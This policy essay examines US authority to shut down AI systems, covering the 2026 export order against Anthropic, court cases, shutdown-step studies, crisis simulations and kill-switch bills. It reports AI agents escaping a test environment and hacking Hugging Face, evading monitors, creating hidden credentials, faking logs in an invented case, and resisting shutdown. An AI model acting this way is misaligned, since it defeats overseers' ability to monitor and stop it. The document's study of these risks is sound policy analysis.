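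The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the negotiations broke down. On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as indispensable to it. On the 27th Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

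The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California, where the district judge found on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, but the judge noted that Pentagon officials had kept negotiating for a contract immediately after the ban and had told the company "we are very close here".

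Anthropic lost its challenge in Washington to the designation made under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the federal appeals court there refused to suspend the designation because the judges did not want to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during an active military conflict. On 25 September they upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

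Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its lawyers argue in the petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

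The California ruling counts in favour of written limits, since a judge enforced a notice requirement and a statutory definition against a cabinet secretary on a matter of national security. But the ruling took six months, and Anthropic meanwhile gave the appeals court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Washington ruling, if it stands, is closer to what Jackson feared than anything that happened in June. A court has approved the use of a security statute against a company for disagreeing about how the government should use its product, and other officials can cite that opinion against other suppliers.

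### Two readings of the June order

The prepared-capacity argument fits June 2026 well. Officials were worried about one safeguard in one product, but no law let them order a repair or a week's pause for testing, so they used the one law that could take effect the same evening. That law covered only foreigners, and because Anthropic could not check nationality, a partial ban became a worldwide shutdown. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that unless the government considers broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have to send private letters of this kind. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed two days earlier.

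This reading omits why the administration had so few tools. Trump had rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order, which directed the Commerce Department to collect safety test results from AI developers. The department had also abandoned a Biden-era rule that put model weights under export control. Supporters of preparation can say that this is why they want a statute, which a new president cannot revoke by signature. But the administration was improvising partly because of its own decisions.

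Proponents of the loaded-weapon argument see June 2026 as a clear case of drift. Congress wrote the 2018 act to keep sensitive goods and know-how from going abroad. Eight years later, officials used it to withdraw an online service from Americans as well as foreigners, while the company concerned was in court against them. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order and said it proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon.

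The two readings are partly compatible. An official who stretches a law in a hurry is improvising, and the law has drifted from its original purpose. The readings differ over whether officials would have behaved better with a narrower law, which depends on what those officials wanted in June.

Officials' treatment of other developers gives mixed evidence on whether they discriminated against Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities and stayed on sale, which looks like discrimination. But Anthropic's new models were stronger than GPT-5.5 in other respects, and when OpenAI was about to release a stronger model, officials asked for a staged release. OpenAI agreed, so nobody knows whether it would have received a letter if it had refused.

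If officials had wanted to punish the company for its stand on surveillance and weapons, they might have demanded that it drop its two restrictions before they lifted the order. The commitments in Lutnick's letter all concern security, which supports the reply. However, Anthropic has not disclosed the exact terms, and personal hostility seems to have affected the talks. Amodei kept in the background, which helped reduce friction, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026). Lutnick addressed his final letter to another executive, Tom Brown.

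Internal records from the days before 12 June would be better evidence than either comparison. The California judge decided the Pentagon case largely on such records, comparing what officials said and did at the time with the reasons they gave later. Nobody has done this for the June order, because Legion's lawsuit ended before the government had to produce any records. An evaluation completed before the letter went out, and a documented request that Anthropic fix the fault first, would support Sacks's account. If the evaluation came after the letter, as the Pentagon's memorandum came after Hegseth's ban, the June order would look much more like retaliation.

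Based on the public evidence, it seems likely that officials had a real security concern and also that they had a low threshold for acting against this particular company. If the power had come with a written trigger, the low threshold would have been easier to detect, because officials would have had to name a standard and people could have seen whether they applied it to everyone else.

### Whether officials would have used an AI statute

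Suppose Congress had passed a bounded AI power in 2025. The earlier cases suggest that officials use such a power if it is fast, suits the crisis and is easier to use than to go around. Lutnick's letter would have been a strong alternative because it required only one signature, with no hearing, agreement from other departments or public explanation. Any statute with a required finding and outside review would have been slower and more exposed to scrutiny. Unless Congress had also barred the use of export law for this purpose, Commerce would have had little reason to choose the statute.

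Officials ignored the framework they had, the 2 June executive order. This is weak evidence of how they would treat a stronger one, because the order bound nobody and the tests under it did not exist yet. But Trump had given other agencies the leading role and Commerce only a consulting one, and Commerce was the department that acted. Better drafting would not remove that problem, since a statute giving shutdown authority to, say, the Department of Homeland Security would not by itself have stopped the Commerce Secretary from using his own.

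The Pentagon's conduct is a stronger test, and here too the availability of a narrow option did not stop officials from using the broad one they wanted. The California judge noted that the department was free to choose another supplier, which would have solved its stated problem. Hegseth instead used a label designed for saboteurs and extended it to all of Anthropic's dealings with defence contractors. The department later conceded that it had made procedural errors in the process.

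Still, a statute might have helped the company and the courts resist. Anthropic obeyed within hours an order that it thought mistaken and that many lawyers thought unauthorised, because refusing risked prosecution. If Congress had specified how the government may withdraw an AI model, the company's lawyers would have had a firm reason to refuse a letter issued some other way, and a judge would have had a reason to back them within days. Ackerman expected a framework law on detention to help in the same way. Such a law works best if it says explicitly that it is the only legal route, as Congress did for surveillance in 1978.

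Congress may do the opposite. If the Remote Access Security Act became law without new safeguards, it would give BIS clear authority over remote use of controlled technology, which would remove the best legal objection to the June order. Congress would then have ratified an improvised power after the fact, as it did with Roosevelt's exclusion order in 1942 and Bush's surveillance programme in 2008. The House passed the bill five months before the letter to Anthropic, so its members were not endorsing what Lutnick did, but the effect on the next company would be the same as if they had been.

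The events of June 2026 suggest low values for two of the quantities in the worked example. Officials would seldom limit themselves to a new power while they could still use the export route, so *d* is low. A new power would also add little to what an abusive holder can already do to a company that has American offices and obeys the law, so *m* is low too. With *d* that low, preparing is worthwhile only if *m* is close to zero. The June order hardly proves that it is, because the next company might challenge such a letter in court and win, and a statute would then give the government a power it lacked.

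### A release limited by request

The government limited access to GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. OpenAI showed officials what its new models could do, and they asked it to release them first to a small group of partners. The company agreed and told the government who the partners were. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as calling this a "short-term step" towards wider release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

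Opponents of a shutdown power can cite this case as a sign that the power is little needed, since a request was enough. But cooperating was easy for OpenAI because GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale, so it had no customers to cut off and only had to delay some revenue. A compulsory power matters in disputes like Anthropic's, where the company stood to lose a product it had launched that week over a danger it did not think was real.

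OpenAI also agreed only two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, while Fable 5 was still offline, and it may have wanted to avoid a similar letter. If that threat did play a part, it supports the prepared-capacity argument less than it may seem, because the government had no bounded power to use and relied on a stretched export law.

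## Whether a government could stop a dangerous AI system today

In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped two AI models in one evening because Anthropic controlled them and obeyed. An AI system that had escaped its operators would be harder to stop, since the company that built it might be unable to comply. Studies of that problem bear on whether the government lacks a capacity it would want and whether one prepared in advance would work.

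### Six steps, from monitoring to cutting the power

The most detailed study is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, which mainly studies energy policy. The study concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to a runaway AI system fast enough. It treats cutting the power as the last of six steps.

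| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system | Developer, or the company using it | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or is compromised |
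| 5 | Force network companies to cut the building off | Internet carriers and exchanges, the building's operator | Many companies must act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6 | Cut the grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

Companies can take the first four steps themselves. If an operator refuses at step 4, a court could compel a shutdown but would need time. The later steps are also cruder. Cancelling an agent's passwords affects only that agent, whereas cutting the power is meant to stop everything in the building.

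The first two steps already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that agents in tests can evade monitoring, and cases of agents obtaining and using accounts unknown to their operators. Companies are trying to improve their monitoring. Axios reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company told its staff to pause any agent that its monitor flags unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic tested its own monitor for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor caught eight of the attacks all ten times and failed to catch 20 of them even once.

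Colgan and colleagues illustrate the failures with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates so many new credentials that nobody has a full list. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

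In their account, the early steps can fail for four reasons: the developer is unwilling to act, it is unable to act, the system has turned the company's tools against it, or people can't agree in time that control is lost. If each failure had a one-in-ten chance and they were unrelated, all four would happen together in one crisis out of 10,000. But a capable system could cause all of them by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge, so the true chance could be far higher.

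### Why cutting the power is a weak last resort

Electricity law does not provide for disconnecting an industrial site at a moment's notice, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). The law's drafters did not foresee a building whose activity could harm people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but an agent could copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

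The government has an emergency power over electricity, but Congress wrote it to maintain supply. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order the "temporary" connection of power plants and transmission lines in a war or emergency. According to *The President and the Power Grid*, the department used this power in an unprecedented way to keep a coal plant open after state and federal regulators had decided the plant wasn't needed.

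In 2026 the department also used section 202(c) to let grid operators make data centres switch to their own backup generators during storms and heat waves (Hoplamazian 2026, *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*). As of July the operators had not used this authority, but early that month one of them, PJM, told large customers to be ready to switch within 15 minutes. An official willing to stretch the statute might therefore get a data centre off the grid quickly, but its computers would keep running. That summer a group of data centres in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid by themselves and switched to backup power, removing about 3 per cent of PJM's demand. To stop the computers, somebody at the site would have to turn off the generators too, so officials would again depend on the operator, as at step 4.

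Colgan and colleagues considered only US authority and only agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They concede that some agents seem able to move to almost any device, and that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent moves faster than officials can find it and issue an order. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so a runaway system could use sites that are smaller, more numerous and harder to notice than the data centres where developers train models.

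They also set aside a "civilizational emergency", in which officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. This is the improvisation claim, which they make in passing and without evidence. If it is right, missing legal authority matters most when a system is dangerous enough for officials to want it off but not dangerous enough for them to break the law. The harm in such cases is more limited, so a new authority to issue orders would prevent less harm than the worst scenarios suggest.

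### Systems that have already spread

Once a system has spread, orders to a particular company or building may achieve little. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, it recommends investing beforehand in resilience, so that the AI has fewer things to attack. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, likewise warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

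The remaining options are drastic. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, has done a preliminary study of three: detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude so that its electromagnetic pulse disables electronics, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI tools against the rogue system. A president who could order the first two at will would have a much more dangerous power than one who could take a single model offline.

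The worked example assumed that a bounded response would cut the harm of a crisis from 50 to 10. If the response worked in only half of all crises and had no effect in the rest, the expected benefit of preparing would fall from 4 to 2, while the expected harm from abuse would stay at 3. With those numbers, preparing does more good than harm only if the response works in more than three crises out of four.

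The expected abuse stays the same because an abusive official would be acting against a company with a known address and with lawyers and staff he can reach. Steps that fail against a hidden agent would work against such a company within hours. This is a serious problem for the prepared-capacity argument, though the June order showed that existing law already gives officials much of the same power over compliant companies.

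### What people did in simulated crises

Several organisations have simulated AI emergencies with officials and experts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran in 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack by themselves and were spreading around the world.

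Players in all four exercises tried to shut down infected machines but found that the government had little ability to do so. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some wanted to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others thought this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

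These responses fit the claim that unprepared officials resort to broad measures, but they are weak evidence. The players risked nothing, and the note-takers concentrated on what information, tools and plans the players wanted, not on whether they would have broken the law. Before they could choose a response, the players also needed to know whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI had launched the attack, and they could not tell. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for conflict over Taiwan, but if an AI was, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. The authority to issue orders would not have resolved that uncertainty.

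*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, the players spent time debating whether this was a national crisis, and they had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk. They were also reluctant to act against the developer because their government had publicly backed and funded it. Then a competitor released an equally capable model whose weights anyone could download, and the government lost its leverage over the first developer.

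This reluctance matters for drift because governments that hesitate to act against companies they have sponsored may use a shutdown power too little against favoured companies and too readily against unpopular ones. Written conditions for using the power would not make a cabinet act against a company it has sponsored.

Smaller exercises showed the same lack of plans. In April 2025, participants at a Washington symposium played US agencies and foreign governments during a suspected loss of control at an AI laboratory. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), one participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, though he doubted that anyone could write a plan for every threat. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the institute concludes from that exercise and another in June 2025 that monitoring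 and response lag well behind what AI models can do.

The federal government ran its first simulation of an AI attack in June 2024, with more than 50 experts from government and companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The four-hour session dealt with how officials and companies share information, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

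Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that AI company executives have also been planning for the public's reaction to a disaster. If they are right to expect a revolt, politicians would be under pressure to take sweeping action, whatever the law allowed at the time.

### Preparation that gives nobody new orders to issue

Officials could fill much of the gap these studies describe without new authority to issue orders. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ways to do so. In one of its scenarios, an AI company uses its newest system to speed up its own research. Evaluators cannot tell whether the system is deceiving them, and worried employees don't know which official to contact. The paper recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with AI company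 employees, an emergency response unit, drills, and plans with triggers agreed beforehand. It also recommends placing government auditors inside AI companies, as regulators do at nuclear plants.

In November 2025 Egan, Michaels and Withers made similar proposals in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They want Congress to fund the Commerce Department's AI testing centre properly and protect whistleblowers, and they want officials and companies to rehearse responses to incidents together. Their proposal closest to compulsion is for officials to draft a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate.

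Somani and colleagues found that governments and companies have no shared way of recognising a loss of control and no clear threshold for an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a warning scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, incidents are widespread, there is evidence that systems are strategically hiding what they do, and the harm is measurable. A government could adopt such a scale without giving anyone new powers. This would help with the failure Colgan and colleagues describe, in which nobody agrees in time that control is lost. A later statute could also use the scale as a trigger. China has taken a comparable but more general step. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

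The case for new authority to issue orders is stronger for steps 4 and 5, where an operator refuses or dozens of network companies have to act at once. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) reviewed the laws that officials might use and concluded that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. It ranked export regulations among the most promising existing tools, two years before the Commerce Department used them on Anthropic. None of those laws requires the kind of independent confirmation Jackson wanted. One way to add it would be to keep a judge on call who could order an operator to shut down within the hour. That would shorten the delay at step 4 without letting the executive act alone. The special surveillance court was meant to work in a similar way.

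Proponents of the loaded-weapon argument can object that collecting information also gives a government power. Officials have to find an agent before they can shut it down, and Somani and colleagues want governments to track computing resources. PJM has proposed a registry of large electricity users to help it manage heat waves, and a similar registry would help officials locate the biggest data centres. But an escaped system could run in much smaller ones. A registry detailed enough to find it would have to cover many ordinary businesses and their customers, which would make it more like the FBI's index of people to detain.

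## What limits the proposed AI shutdown powers contain

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. Two members of the House, the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, brought in the AI Kill Switch Act that week. The sponsors also cited the June order against Anthropic and complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised them for acting "before a crisis forces the question".

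The bill is a good test of whether legislators can write reliable limits into an emergency power before the emergency. The harder case is an official who wants to cripple a company for its opinions or its customers, since a well-meaning official would seldom push against those limits. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* described the Trump administration's authority to decide when to use the switch as "the catch".

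### Which companies the bill covers

The bill, H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain a shutdown capability and authorise the Secretary of Homeland Security to order them to use it. The Secretary (Markwayne Mullin as of November 2026) would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto an order, and the president appoints all of these officials.

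In the text that Lieu posted, the bill covers a company that meets all of these conditions:

1. It runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that contains one.
2. It offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

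These thresholds would protect most organisations that a vindictive official might dislike, such as a small developer with unpopular customers. They would also exempt some that a conscientious official would want to cover, including a laboratory that built a powerful system but sold nothing, and the mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' invented case, which adapts a leading developer's model and loses control of it. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He called them a difficult problem.

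The $100 million condition also appears to depend on current prices. If the price of cloud computing fell by half, a system that took $150 million of computing power to develop would be counted as costing $75 million and would no longer meet the definition.

The Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year, so the initial numbers could change. The U.S. House bill lists factors to consider, including the burden on small businesses, but also allows any other factor the Secretary thinks relevant. A hostile Secretary could therefore lower the revenue threshold until it reached a particular company, but making the rule would take months and be open to public comment and lawsuits. Congress could let the Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, though the law would then fall behind if dangerous systems became cheap to build.

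### The incidents that allow an order

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system, or interference with one.
2. Unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by a system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
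4. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill lets officials act on warning signs that need not have harmed anyone, as well as on mass casualties, which Ackerman would make them wait for. Outsiders could check only the casualty threshold by counting.

The last kind is very broad. The bill's examples, such as a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission or gains access to its own weights, do not limit the definition. A customer-service agent that gave unauthorised refunds to improve its ratings would arguably qualify. Semafor reports that people have already caught AI models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable off switches. If most developers' systems sometimes try such things in ordinary use, the requirement of an incident would restrain the Secretary very little, because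 he could nearly always find one at the company he wanted to stop and ignore the same behaviour at its competitors.

The wording on sabotage has a different flaw, because it does not specify who must commit the sabotage. If a company's staff delayed carrying out a doubtful instruction, that might count as sabotage and could then justify an order under the act.

The bill does not count an incident that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece opposing the bill, points out that this excludes the kind of event that prompted the bill. The Secretary's lawyers could answer that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI's models had left theirs. But the bill doesn't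 define "other structured testing", so a court would have to settle the question.

The June dispute fits the bill's definitions no better. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards while testing it for weaknesses, the model hid nothing, and nobody reported any damage. The bill's sponsors said it addressed the problems behind both episodes, but its authority to issue orders may not have applied to either. An official who found the definitions too narrow could turn to export law again.

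### What an order could require

An order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, a standard that a judge could enforce. The Secretary could order the company to stop the system from producing any output, cut off its users or shut it down. The sponsors' announcement describes a graduated response that starts with slowing a system down, but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider making companies capable of such partial measures. A company might therefore be able only to run its system normally or stop it completely, which would make a proportionate order hard to write. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June, when it could not separate foreign users from American ones.

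Among the listed actions, companies would have to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary identified as a risk. The risk could be of another covered incident, or of a violation of the law or the company's terms of service. An order may include any listed action, so after a real incident a hostile Secretary could try to have particular customers cut off because they might break a company's rules. The customers could argue that this was out of proportion to the incident, but the bill provides an appeal only for the company, which might not want to fight for them. Congress could delete the reference to terms of service without making the power any less useful against a runaway system.

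Other provisions would make a secret or irreversible order difficult. The company would have to tell users about the order as far as practicable, so voters would probably hear of it. It would also have to preserve the model's weights, which would let it restore the service later, and its records of what the system did, which a court could use to examine what had happened.

The company would keep control of the shutdown mechanism. The Secretary would order the company to act and then verify that it had done so, by inspecting its premises if necessary. Carrying out an abusive order would still require the company's engineers to cooperate, and they could delay while the company's lawyers went to court.

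The Secretary could also investigate, demand documents and compel testimony to enforce the act at any time, even without an incident. Documents that companies submitted would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to notice if the government was investigating one company much more than the others. Cole's history of the FBI's detention lists shows that the routine work of preparing an emergency power can do damage even if nobody ever uses the power.

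### Appeals, fines and reports

A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and a petition left unanswered would count as refused. A company could be offline for a week before learning that its petition had failed, and the bill would not require the Secretary to explain the order to the company.

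Counting silence as refusal also helps the company, because the Secretary could not stall by leaving a petition unanswered. The company could seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington at any point in the first 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no standard of review. Under the general rules for reviewing federal agencies, the judges could probably suspend an order while they considered it, but the same court refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

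Speed matters because some abuses take only a few days. Suppose a president wanted to take a popular chatbot offline ten days before an election. The Secretary could leave the petition unanswered so that it failed on the seventh day. Unless the judges acted within the remaining three days, the chatbot would stay offline through the election, even if the company won in court months later. Users would know about the order, and the president might lose votes over it, so public anger would probably protect a popular chatbot better than the appeal procedure.

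The penalties are civil. Violating the act could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and disobeying an order up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe that much in 25 days. A much larger company could afford to refuse an order for several days while it asked a court for help. Anthropic had less room to refuse in June, because Lutnick had also threatened criminal penalties.

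After issuing an order, the Secretary would have to send Congress a report on the incident, the company and the actions ordered. The bill sets no deadline for the report, does not require the Secretary to publish it and does not provide for a vote.

### What the bill leaves out

The bill sets no expiry date for orders or for the law itself, and Congress would not vote at any stage. Ackerman's scheme dealt with detaining people, so the bill need not match it, but comparing the two shows which limits the bill lacks.

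| Feature | Ackerman's emergency law | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Event required | An attack that kills many civilians and threatens more | Any covered incident, including some that harm nobody |
| How long officials can act alone | One or two weeks | No limit |
| Who must agree to continue | The legislature, by majorities that rise to 80 per cent | Nobody |
| What legislators learn | Everything, through committees the opposition controls | What the Secretary reports |
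| Compensation for mistakes | Paid from the agency's own budget | None |
| Role of judges | Check that the required vote took place, and hear detainees after 45 to 60 days | Hear the company's appeal as soon as it files |

The bill is better than Ackerman's scheme in that a company could go to a judge on the first day. Otherwise it relies on the executive to restrain itself. An order would continue until the Secretary lifted it or a court struck it down, and legislators who objected would have to pass a new law over the president's likely veto.

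An expiry date on shutdown orders would reduce safety only slightly. In June, Anthropic trained a new filter and settled the dispute in 18 days. If orders lapsed after three weeks unless a judge extended them, a company would usually have time to repair a faulty model, and the Secretary could ask for longer if the danger persisted. Extending the order would hardly matter if the system had already escaped to machines outside the company's control. *Chadha*, the ruling that ended congressional vetoes, permits such a date.

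The bill also doesn't make itself the only legal way to withdraw an AI model, and this omission may matter more. The sponsors described the use of export law as awkward, but they left the Commerce Department free to use it again. A Secretary who disliked the bill's reporting and appeal rules could ask a colleague at Commerce to send a letter instead. The 1978 surveillance law had an exclusivity rule, which helped the officials who objected to Bush's secret programme. Without one in this bill, a hostile president could use either the bill or export law, whichever suited the case.

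### A switch that only the company may use

The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way for people to shut it down, but it would not authorize the government to order a shutdown. Kennedy said that the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for activating the switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) wrongly described the bill as letting the government shut down any dangerous system, which is closer to Lieu's bill.

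On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if one senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, saying Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements on it. He worried that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause further delay.

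The next day Paul called it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026). He wanted to hear from people in the industry first. He also warned that haste could kill innovation, according to *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı.

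These reasons concern breadth and haste. None of them is the loaded-weapon argument, which would have been a weak objection to this bill anyway. Kennedy's law would give a future president no authority to order a shutdown. It would make an order issued under another law somewhat easier to enforce, because a company could no longer claim that it had no way to comply. But a company that sells access to a model on its own servers can already cut off its customers, as Anthropic did in June. The requirement would make the most difference for AI agents that run inside customers' own systems.

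Kennedy's approach depends on companies being willing to stop their own systems. Colgan and colleagues listed an unwilling developer as one of four reasons early containment can fail, and Kennedy's law would not help with that. A reluctant company would still have a working switch, but officials who wanted it used would have to persuade the company, ask a court or improvise.

### Whether a required switch is itself a weakness

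The opinion piece in CyberScoop calls any compulsory off switch a backdoor, a deliberately built-in weakness that attackers will look for. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing the government access. In 1994, researchers found a serious flaw that let unauthorised people exploit the same access. The article concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since the Clipper Chip threatened secrecy, while an off switch threatens the availability of a service. It argues that once banks, power grids and water systems depend on AI agents, an attacker who could trigger the switch could disrupt all of them. It adds that foreign governments would avoid American AI systems that Washington could turn off.

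The worry about foreign customers is well founded, but the June order had already given those customers cause for concern before any bill existed. The security argument is weaker against Lieu's bill than against the Clipper Chip, because the government would not hold a key to the system. The bill would mostly require a control that large providers of hosted models already have and need to protect. The security argument would be much stronger if the Secretary wrote rules interpreting that requirement to mean a remote switch inside every customer's installation. An attacker who gained access to such a switch could do as much harm as a hostile president, without needing a covered incident or notifying anybody.

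Other critics doubt that a switch would work or that anyone needs it yet. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that kill switches would not hold up in the long run, The News International reports. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), another opinion piece, calls the scenarios behind the bill science fiction. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). He prefers compulsory monitoring. If both Gates and Hinton are right, switches would be useful only between the time when AI systems start resisting their operators and the time when they succeed. That would strengthen the case for a sunset, because Congress should not keep the order authority once it is useful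 only against companies.

### Blocking a model before release

In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a different power, which would let the government block unsafe models and include protection against favouritism in how officials used it. Blocking a model before its release avoids some of the worst features of an emergency order. Nobody depends on the model yet, so there is time for a hearing, and a mistaken decision delays the developer. But it does nothing about a system that passes the tests and later behaves badly, or one that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did.

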